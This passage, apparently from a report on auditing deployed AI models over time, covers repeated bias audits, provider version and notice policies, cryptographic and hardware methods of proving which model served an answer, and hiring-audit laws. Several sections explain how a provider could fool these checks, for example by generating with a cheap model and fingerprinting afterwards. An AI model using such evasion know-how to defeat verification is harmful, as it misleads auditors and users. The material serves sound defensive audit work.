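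An outside monitor could easily have missed the routing error too. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, an auditor sending 15 requests a day, as in the 23-day run, would have reached one on only 11% of days. At the peak rate of 16%, this would have risen to 93% of days, but only two or three of the 15 answers would have come from a wrong server, too few to push the average distance above 0.5 for four days. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the error never affected more than 0.18% of requests. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request misrouted, and some of them got much worse service than one would expect from the overall percentages. To detect such a fault, an auditor therefore needs to send requests from many accounts and sessions.

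Anthropic says the faults were accidental and that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify this from the model's answers, but the technical account is specific and embarrassing enough to be credible. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its production systems.

### Face analysis after a public audit

A property test can also measure how a provider responds to the audit itself. In May 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested commercial services that classify gender from photographs of faces, using pictures of members of parliament chosen to balance gender and skin type. The services from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (which sells its service as Face++) made far more mistakes on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018.

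By the time of the re-audit, Microsoft, Megvii and IBM had all released new versions. IBM released its version 66 days after the researchers sent out their findings, and the other two took about 190 days. The difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. These gaps narrowed because the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 points, while the rate for lighter-skinned men, already very low, hardly changed.

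Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%. This suggests that being named in an audit pressures a company to improve, but the comparison is weak because nobody had measured these two services in 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point.

The researchers had not given the photographs to any company between the two tests, so the companies were less likely to have tuned their models to the images. But the companies' servers had processed the same photographs during the first audit, so new ones would have made the second test more convincing.

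### Funding decisions measured three times

The companies in the face-analysis study announced their new versions. Facchini looked for changes in an audited property when the model's name had stayed the same. The audit gives a language model the role of an investor, along with a short pitch for a start-up and the founder's name and university. The model returns a decision on whether to invest and an amount in euros.

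The pitch stays the same while the founder's name and university vary. The 36 names signal the founder's gender and one of six origins. The six universities are in three countries. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represent elite education, and the University of Utah, the University of Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology represent non-elite education. Facchini submitted each of the 216 resulting profiles 25 times, so a full run takes 5,400 calls.

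| Date | Models and pitches | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | 4 models, 1 pitch | 21,600 |
| 14 September 2026 | 6 models, the same pitch | 32,400 |
| 18–19 October 2026 | 6 models, 6 pitches | 194,400 |

The total is 248,400 calls. The main quantity is the elite premium, the extra money that founders from elite universities receive. Facchini chose this premium because it is large and common enough to track, and does not argue that it is unfair. The study expresses it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect.

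### One dated model, a year apart

Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. The date in the name identifies a fixed version. Facchini sent identical prompts both times and compared nine effects. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d on the three dates. The origin effects are relative to White American names, and the foreign university effects are relative to American universities. The last two columns give p-values for the change from 2025 to September 2026.

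| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.084 | 0.585 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.480 | 1.000 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.131 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 0.158 | 0.790 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.417 | 1.000 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.330 | 1.000 |
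| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.526 | 1.000 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.039 | 0.312 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.102 | 0.609 |

A joint test of all nine effects gives a p-value of 0.005, so the overall pattern very probably changed. But no single effect is significant after the Holm correction, a slightly more powerful version of the Bonferroni correction. With nine effects, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, or about 0.006, and the smallest here is 0.015. The joint test can still be significant because it can combine several modest changes, none of which is convincing alone.

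The p-values in the table count each name as one piece of evidence, because Facchini wants conclusions that would also hold for other names. If each call counts separately instead, four changes are significant after the correction: the smaller elite premium, the disappearance of the premium for French names, and the smaller penalties for Chinese and British universities. That analysis tests only whether the model now treats these 36 names differently.

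The stricter analysis had little chance of confirming the fall of 0.10 in the elite premium, because with 36 names it has 80% power only for changes in d of at least 0.18, or 0.23 after the correction. More calls would not have helped much with the effects of origin either. Average amounts varied more between names than random answers can explain, and about two thirds of that variance in 2025 would have remained however often Facchini repeated the calls. An auditor therefore needs more French names to find out how a model treats French founders.

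An auditor can still rule out a large change in the elite premium. An equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is a large change, rejects a change of 0.20 or more. The premium was therefore somewhat smaller or about the same. In euros, it fell from 16,950 to 12,966. After a year, a certificate would still have been correct about the direction of the bias, but might not have been correct about its size.

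### What a repeat after five weeks adds

To see how much the results vary over a short period, Facchini repeated the September 2026 runs five weeks later. For GPT-4.1, the elite premium changed by 0.01 and no effect changed significantly. The changes over the year were at least four times as large as those over five weeks for the elite premium, French names, Han Chinese names and British universities. For female founders and for Latinx and Kurdish names, they were less than twice as large.

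Results from the other models make this baseline look less secure. The DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no change that remained significant after correction. But the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a larger change than GPT-4.1's in a year, and it passed the strict test. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, which did not pass. That model's premium had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so it may just be unstable.

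In Claude's October run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes, at about 23 calls a minute, and the rest took 18 minutes, at about 240 a minute. Answers to identical prompts also varied more than in September. Something about how Anthropic served the model may have changed, but Facchini cannot tell whether the new result was a lasting change or a temporary fluctuation. One repeat per model is too few to estimate the normal variation between runs. Several runs in the weeks after the audit would have given a much better baseline.

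### When a successor replaces the audited model

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available by September 2026, so Facchini compared each with its provider's newer model. The joint test found a difference in all four pairs. The table gives the elite premium both in average euros, counting a refusal to invest as zero, and as Cohen's d. The p-value is for the change in euros and is corrected across all four pairs and nine effects.

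| Provider | Premium in euros, old and new | Cohen's d, old and new | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 and 24,987 | 0.37 and 0.34 | 0.600 |
| Google | 32,141 and 21,051 | 0.42 and 0.41 | 0.160 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 and 75,055 | 0.24 and 0.77 | 0.036 |
| Mistral | 24,084 and 19,691 | 0.23 and 0.51 | 1.000 |

The premium in euros and Cohen's d can change in opposite directions. Mistral's premium fell slightly in euros but more than doubled as Cohen's d, because the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros, while d fell slightly. An auditor therefore has to choose the measure before the second test, or a provider could pick whichever makes its update look better.

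DeepSeek's new model also favors elite founders differently. The old model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and the new one funds them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the premium for elite founders shrank from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who monitored only the size of investments would have reported an improvement.

Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day. In the other pairs, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the effect of the new model can't be distinguished from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

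The premium nevertheless almost always favoured elite founders. It did so in all 16 runs with the original pitch. In October 2026, with six pitches for different kinds of business, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch and significant in 33. The other three all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium varied more. For each of the other five models, the largest premium across the six pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. Some of this variation may come from timing, because Facchini ran the pitches in the same order for every model.

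### What caused the change in GPT-4.1

The prompts were identical, so the change over the year did not come from the auditor asking something different. OpenAI may have served the same model differently or put another model behind the dated name, and the prompts alone are not enough to tell which. Facchini claims only that the outputs returned under that name had changed.

In 2025 the auditor's software did not store the model name returned with each response, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reached that far back when Facchini checked. The evidence that the first run used GPT-4.1 is therefore the code that sent the requests. From 2026 the software stored the returned name, which matched the requested one in every call. Claude's results changed even though the names matched, so a matching name does not prove that a model still behaves the same way.

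Facchini also formed the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds of data, and describes those two studies as a check for consistency with the theory. The GPT-4.1 result is best read as good evidence that one model changed on one task. It does not show how quickly audits become outdated.

### Dating a change and measuring its effect

The hourly record costs a few cents a year and can date a large change to within about a day, but it does not show whether the change matters. Facchini's audit measures an effect that a regulator could care about, but it only places the change in GPT-4.1 within a twelve-month period, during which the change could have happened on any day or in several steps.

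An auditor could combine the two methods by running the cheap test every hour and repeating the property test after an alarm. However, Chauvin and colleagues set a high alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, so the cheap test could miss a change in how a model treats different founders unless a typical token became 2.7 times more or less likely. The auditor would therefore still need to run some property tests on a fixed timetable.

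The two kinds of record overlapped briefly for GPT-4.1. Chauvin and colleagues were collecting log probabilities from the GPT-4.1 family when Facchini ran the first test on 14 September 2025. Ten days later, OpenRouter stopped accepting their one-token requests to those models. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change at any OpenAI endpoint through December. If Facchini's change was real, it came after their GPT-4.1 record ended, was too small for their detection rule, or affected something they were not monitoring. An unbroken record of the same dated version, with a more sensitive threshold, could have narrowed down these possibilities.

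## Notices, version records and proofs supplied by the provider

Outside tests could show that GPT-4.1's answers had changed within a year, but not what OpenAI had done to the model. A provider could settle such questions by announcing its changes, or by proving that each answer came from the audited version. The auditor has to trust an announcement, whereas a cryptographic proof requires very little trust but takes far more work to produce.

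### Notice periods and contracts

Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of six firms, as of 29 October 2026. The table covers the five firms that served the models in the funding audit. It lists how much notice each firm says it gives before retiring a generally available model, and how much it gave for a model in the audit.

| Firm | Stated notice | Notice given |
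|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None yet, model still in service |
| Together AI, host of DeepSeek's models | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date (DeepSeek-V3.1) |
| Google | None | 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral are the only firms whose stated notice can be compared with the notice they gave, and both gave half of what they had stated. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Two cases are too few to show how often firms give less notice than they state.

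None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and each reserves the firm's right to change or discontinue the service. Customers may leave but cannot insist on keeping the old model. The notice periods appear in documentation that the firms can edit at any time. Anthropic's 60-day notice period, for example, is not in its commercial terms. Facchini was the only coder and worked with the help of a language model. The review covered only public documents, so privately negotiated contracts may promise more.

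Notice of a model's retirement is still useful because the auditor can test the old and new models side by side while both are available. A language-model audit of 5,400 calls can take little more than an hour, so three days' notice may be enough. A lender's auditor who needs five months to collect applicants would need much longer notice.

These periods apply when a provider retires a model, not when it changes how the model is served. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output, but it doesn't date those changes there. Anthropic did give a date for one such change, 1 July 2026, when it redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter.

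### What a version label proves

Four of the six firms document aliases, which are general model names that the provider redirects to newer models. Mistral warns that changes can affect users of an alias without notice. Four firms also offer pinned names, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, for versions that are meant to stay fixed. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about its pinned models, but it does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

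Many services also return a model name with each answer. The provider's own software writes this name, so it shows what the provider claims to have served. The answers may not show that one model has replaced another, even when the provider has announced the change. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It disclosed this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

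A new version label is a good reason to run a check, but an unchanged label is only weak evidence that the model is the same. Storing the labels takes almost no effort and keeps a written record of the provider's claims, which later evidence may contradict. If the provider also signs each label cryptographically, it cannot later deny having made the claim, but it can still sign a false one.

### Binding the provider to the audited parameters

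A stronger record starts with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If the auditor records the hash of the model's parameters at the audit, the provider cannot later present other parameters as the audited ones.

For a very simple model, the hash could reveal the parameters. If a lender approves everyone above a threshold between 300 and 850, a competitor could hash all 551 possible thresholds and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a long secret random number before hashing, which produces what cryptographers call a hiding commitment. Large models usually need a Merkle tree, in which the provider hashes the file in pieces, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The provider can then show that one piece belongs to the file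 without revealing the rest.

A hash of the parameters doesn't cover everything that affects a model's answers. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received answers from the language model Grok under a modified system prompt. Grok's provider blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. None of the three changes would have altered a hash of Grok's parameters. The provider should therefore also commit to the system prompt, the filters and the settings.

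A provider can publish the correct hash for a model and still answer users with a different model, so it also has to show that each answer came from the committed model.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor. The processor hashes the program loaded into the environment and signs the hash with a key that the chip maker built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with the one recorded at the audit. The environment must also sign each answer, because otherwise the provider could show the auditor a genuine environment and serve users from another machine.

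dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, an informal survey, names Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell processors as the practical way to do this for language models. It also describes a product, Tinfoil's Modelwrap, that ties a commitment to the weights to the signed hash. If the system prompt and filters are part of the measured program, the signature covers them too.

The auditor now has to trust the chip maker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the guarantee depends on the maker's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use). The method also requires particular graphics processors and doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips.

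### Fingerprints of the computation

An auditor who holds a copy of the model can check answers without special hardware. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider attach a fingerprint of these numbers to its answers:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest numbers in the last hidden state, which rounding affects least. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 128 out of 4,096.
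2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the answer token by token.
4. The auditor compares its own numbers with the fingerprint. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

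Across different processors and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches. Every run with a different model had at least 125, and even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes, but they set the thresholds after looking at the same honest runs, which makes the absence of false alarms weaker evidence. They also expect small fine-tunes and minor prompt changes to be harder to detect, and found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

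A provider can also get around the method by letting a cheaper model write the answer, running the audited model over the finished text, and attaching the resulting fingerprint. The fingerprint would pass, because it shows only that the audited model processed the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that the provider must still run the correct model over the text, but that this pass often processes tokens three to five times faster than generation, so a provider with a cheap enough substitute could still save money.

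### Re-running an answer with the same seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how each token was chosen. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. A random-number generator produces the noise, and anyone who starts it from the same number, called the seed, gets the same noise.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and the seed produces noise of −0.2 and 0.6. The totals are 1.8 and 2.1, so the model should answer "no". The auditor records a gap of 0.3 if the provider returned "yes" and zero if it returned "no". Rounding differences can change which answer has the higher total when the totals are close, but they rarely produce large gaps. The auditor caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with that of honest runs.

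In the Token-DiFR test, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and auditor. The test distinguished 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed a few thousand tokens for 8-bit compression, which the rank test of Zhu and colleagues had mostly failed to detect. A provider could fool a simpler test based on average surprisal by adjusting the temperature, but this did not work against Token-DiFR.

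The auditor still has to decide which differences an honest provider could produce. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a popular software library produced differences about as large as those from compressing the model's working memory. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from the setups they counted as honest. Even then, their main score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from one of 1.0 on mixed hardware, though other ways of combining the differences could.

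The method requires the weights, the full prompt, the seed and the provider's sampling rule. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the auditor confidential access to all four. At temperature zero the seed is unnecessary, so anyone can spot-check an open model today. But a dishonest provider could pass these checks by serving the correct model only at temperature zero.

### A cryptographic proof, step by step

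With a cryptographic proof, the auditor can check a computation without repeating it. If the proof also hides private inputs such as the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes an open-source system for language models that works as follows:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic with a fixed rule for every rounding. The same prompt and seed then always give the same answer.
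2. It publishes the Merkle root of the converted parameters. If the original weights are public, anyone can recompute the root.
3. The user sends a prompt and a random number. The seed depends on that number, so the provider can't choose it.
4. The provider runs the converted model and returns the answer.
5. It then goes through the computation again, writes every step as an equation between whole numbers, and commits to all the intermediate values.
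6. It combines the equations into claims about polynomials and shows that these hold at random points. A hash of the earlier commitments determines the points, so the provider can't pick convenient ones.
7. The auditor checks the proof using the root, the prompt, the random number and the answer.

The sixth step works because two different polynomials rarely have the same value at a random point. For example, x² and 5x − 6 are equal only when x is 2 or 3, so a test at a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 would fail to distinguish them 0.2% of the time. Sable draws most of its test points from about 2^124 values, and Solberg puts the proof's overall soundness error, roughly the chance that a false claim is accepted, at 2^−103.

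A proof covers every generated token, the random choices and where the answer stops, so the provider can't cut an answer short to save money.

### What proofs cost now

In 2024, the zkLLM system needed close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Sable proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 141 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

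Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so few providers would prove every answer. They could commit to a log of all their answers and prove a random sample that the auditor picks afterwards. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 5% to the computing time. If another model produced 1% of the logged answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the replay formula. At Sable's price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens each cost about $19.

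Sable is unsuitable for closed models because its proofs reveal some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the whole model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. Solberg reports that it proves about 111 tokens a second on one processor, with proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, though, each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the most probable next token. A looser option checks every token of a stored answer. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply the provider has cut short.

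Proofs are much easier to produce for small predictors. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports proving a language model with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds on a laptop and checking the proof in half a second. A typical credit scorer is far smaller, so a lender could probably generate a proof for every decision.

Providers can also prove how they changed a model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving an update of 1,000 steps would take 33 to 67 hours, which is feasible for an occasional disclosed update.

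### Proving the model that was audited

Converting a model to whole numbers changes it. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on benchmarks of general knowledge and school mathematics. A change of this size could matter for an audited property, so the auditor should audit the converted version. The model's answers during the audit should also come with proofs against the published root. Otherwise the provider could show the auditor one model and commit to another.

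Song's design avoids the conversion. The provider serves its normal model and commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. A program then proves a random sample of the computation, allowing for ordinary rounding. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k

The default settings tolerate a σ of just under 50%, so a provider could replace nearly half the tokens of every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit on σ to 10% means a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The system is also less mature than Sable. A proof for a model with 600 million parameters takes 450 seconds, and the argument that it reveals nothing is incomplete.

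### What the auditor must still assume

The table compares what the auditor needs for each kind of evidence and the main weakness that remains.

| Evidence | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Hash of the approved program | Flaws in the chip, its firmware or the maker's keys |
| TOPLOC | The model and the full prompt | Another model may have written the text |
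| Token-DiFR | The model, the full prompt, the seed and the sampling rule | Small changes can look like honest differences |
| Sable | Merkle root, full prompt and the user's random number | Covers only the converted model |
| FlashProve-Next | Commitment, request and answer | Tolerates a large share of wrong computation |

If the provider attaches such evidence to every user's answers, or must produce it on demand, the auditor can choose which answers to check after users have received them. The auditor then no longer has to make its queries look like ordinary use or keep the dates of its checks secret. The recorded hash also gives the auditor a reference that the provider can't alter. Sable's computation is exact, so the auditor doesn't need to know how much honest answers vary, but TOPLOC and Token-DiFR still require this knowledge to set their thresholds.

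None of these methods ensures that everyone gets the same model. A lender could still use a different one in its branches, where nobody receives a proof. To prevent this, the auditor needs either a complete list of decisions or applicants who know to reject any decision that comes without a proof.

A valid proof also doesn't cover steps outside the proved computation. When Anthropic added its new filter to Fable 5, a proof based on the weights alone would still have been valid for every answer that passed the filter. Likewise, a lender could run the audited model on a false income and produce a valid proof of the resulting refusal. Applicants would have to see the inputs to notice the false income.

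### Monitoring hiring without revealing who belongs to which group

Proof that a predictor is unchanged does not rule out data drift, so the auditor still needs to measure the audited property on current cases. Measuring fairness requires sensitive data such as gender or ethnicity, which job applicants may not want to give to an employer or an auditor. For hiring, *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data.

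*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) describes a version for two parties. In an invented example, three people whose groups are coded 1, 0 and 1 apply for a job, and the employer hires the first two. Each applicant splits their code into two random-looking shares whose sum, ignoring any hundreds, equals the code. They send one share to the employer and the other to the auditor.

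| | Code | Employer's share | Auditor's share | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 | Yes |
| Applicant 2 | 0 | 85 | 15 | Yes |
| Applicant 3 | 1 | 12 | 89 | No |

The employer's shares add up to 134 and the auditor's to 168. The total is 302, and dropping the hundreds leaves 2, so two applicants belong to group 1. For the two people hired, the sums are 122 and 79. They total 201, which leaves 1, so one of the two belongs to group 1. The employer hired one of the two applicants in group 1 and the only applicant in group 0, a gap of 50 percentage points. Neither party has seen anyone's code. With only three applicants, the totals could still reveal someone's code, so a real system would report only on larger groups.

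*Co-designing for Compliance* describes a system whose requirements were worked out with legal and industry experts and whose core parts, from recording hiring decisions to displaying the results, were built in an industrial setting. This shows that such a system is feasible, but not yet that it works in routine use. The system would also spare an auditor from guessing gender from first names, as Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had to do.

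The protocol in the example assumes that both parties follow it. If the employer and the auditor pooled their shares, they could read every applicant's code. If the employer changed its shares or entered false hiring decisions, the computed gap would be wrong and the auditor would see nothing unusual. More elaborate protocols can detect tampering with the calculation, but not false hiring decisions. To check the decisions, the auditor could ask a random sample of applicants whether they were hired. The result also depends on who agrees to share their data. If rejected applicants in one group decline more often than others, the hiring rate for that group will look higher than it is.

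## What laws require when an audited system changes

A provider has little reason to keep version records or prove its computations unless a customer or a law requires it. Laws on audited systems differ mainly in what triggers a new check. Some set a date for it, some require it when the system changes, and some require the provider to monitor the system for as long as it is in use.

### One audit a year for hiring tools

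New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates for a job or promotion with an automated tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. DCWP's official guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, responsible for the audit.

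Neither the law nor DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires a new audit when the tool changes. Neither defines how much a tool must change before it is no longer the one the auditor tested, though one could argue that a rebuilt tool meets that description. The law requires employers to publish the tool's "distribution date", but DCWP defined this as the date the employer began using the tool. The date therefore stays the same through every later update and can't serve as a version label.

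Even a new audit may provide little information about the current version. The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning the results of the tool's past use, and DCWP sets no limit on the data's age. In one of its examples, an employer has three years of data. Suppose a tool selected 50% of men and 45% of women for 30 months, and then an update cut the rate for women to 35% for the last six months. If equal numbers applied each month, the pooled rate for women is 43.3%, which is 0.87 of the rate for men. The current version's ratio is 0.70, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The auditor could avoid this problem by reporting each version separately, but would need to know when the tool changed.

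The law also does not require employers to act on bad audit results, although anti-discrimination law still applies. An employer that uses a tool without a valid audit owes up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. A full year of violations could cost up to $546,500. An employer whose vendor replaces the model a week after the audit owes nothing under this law until the audit's year is up.

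### What reviewers found in New York

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor from 2024. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have stopped using the tool, the search may have missed some reports, and an audit from December 2023 was not yet due for renewal.

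The renewed audits were poor evidence of whether the tools had changed. Some appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's audit, which gave the employer a newly dated audit with no new information. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a tool had changed substantially between audits. They also found that employers or auditors had posted new reports at the old web addresses, erasing the earlier results. A few auditors who lacked historical data had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their results would not reflect any change the vendor made to the tool.

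Gerchick and colleagues recommend that every report state a version number and the period its data cover, and that the enforcing agency keep all reports in a public archive. Outsiders could then at least compare one year's results with the next. These changes would not help with employers that publish nothing. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, but employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove a violation.

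In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP relied mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Complaints are also unlikely to reveal model changes, because job applicants cannot see when a vendor updates its software.

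DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It has since gained staff, money and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner and lists algorithmic decision-making among the agency's priorities. Stricter enforcement could lead more employers to commission their yearly audits, but the law would still not require them to do anything when a tool changes between audits.

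### Yearly audits of platforms and frontier developers

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks of its algorithms. Such an audit is broader than measuring one predictor's error rate. Article 42 requires the company to publish reports on its content moderation every six months.

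Article 34 of the Act also requires a company to assess risks every year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The company initially decides which features qualify, and it might not consider an update to an existing ranking model a new feature.

The audits and reports come at predictable intervals, and in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a firm that knew every audit date and misreported only in between was never caught. The European Commission can make this harder by inspecting a company or ordering access to its algorithms at other times. Researchers approved by the authorities can also request data under Article 40, but access has been difficult in practice. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier work on restrictions at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta that left "audit blind-spots", and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing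 to give researchers access to public data.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law with such a requirement, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit is better suited to checking a developer's governance than the behaviour of its models. If a developer replaced its main model every three months and the auditor examined only the one in service, three of the four models each year would go unexamined.

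### Changes that require a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a change to an AI system can require a new check. The Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

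Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a company that supplies a credit scorer to lenders began selling it for choosing tenants, the new purpose would probably require a new assessment. Retraining the scorer as planned in the original documentation would not require one.

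An unplanned update that widens the lender's approval gap from 3 points to 8 is harder to classify. The Act sets no limit on such a gap, so the update would count as substantial only if it affected compliance with a broader requirement, such as the duty to examine training data for bias or to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on which changes are substantial.

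The provider usually makes this decision alone. For credit and hiring systems, it also carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. Some biometric systems need a certificate from an independent organization called a notified body. The provider must tell that body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the certificate expires after at most four years. A credit scorer's assessment has no expiry date, and its provider has no outside assessor to notify of changes.

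Article 111 generally exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. This gives a provider with an old credit scorer an incentive to stay outside the rules by leaving it as it is or by describing each update as minor.

### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes frequent retraining of medical software impractical. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan describes the intended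 changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

Take software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, an example from an FDA discussion paper of 2019. With invented numbers, its plan might work like this:

1. The manufacturer may retrain the software on recordings from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. It may not change the software's purpose or the signals it reads.
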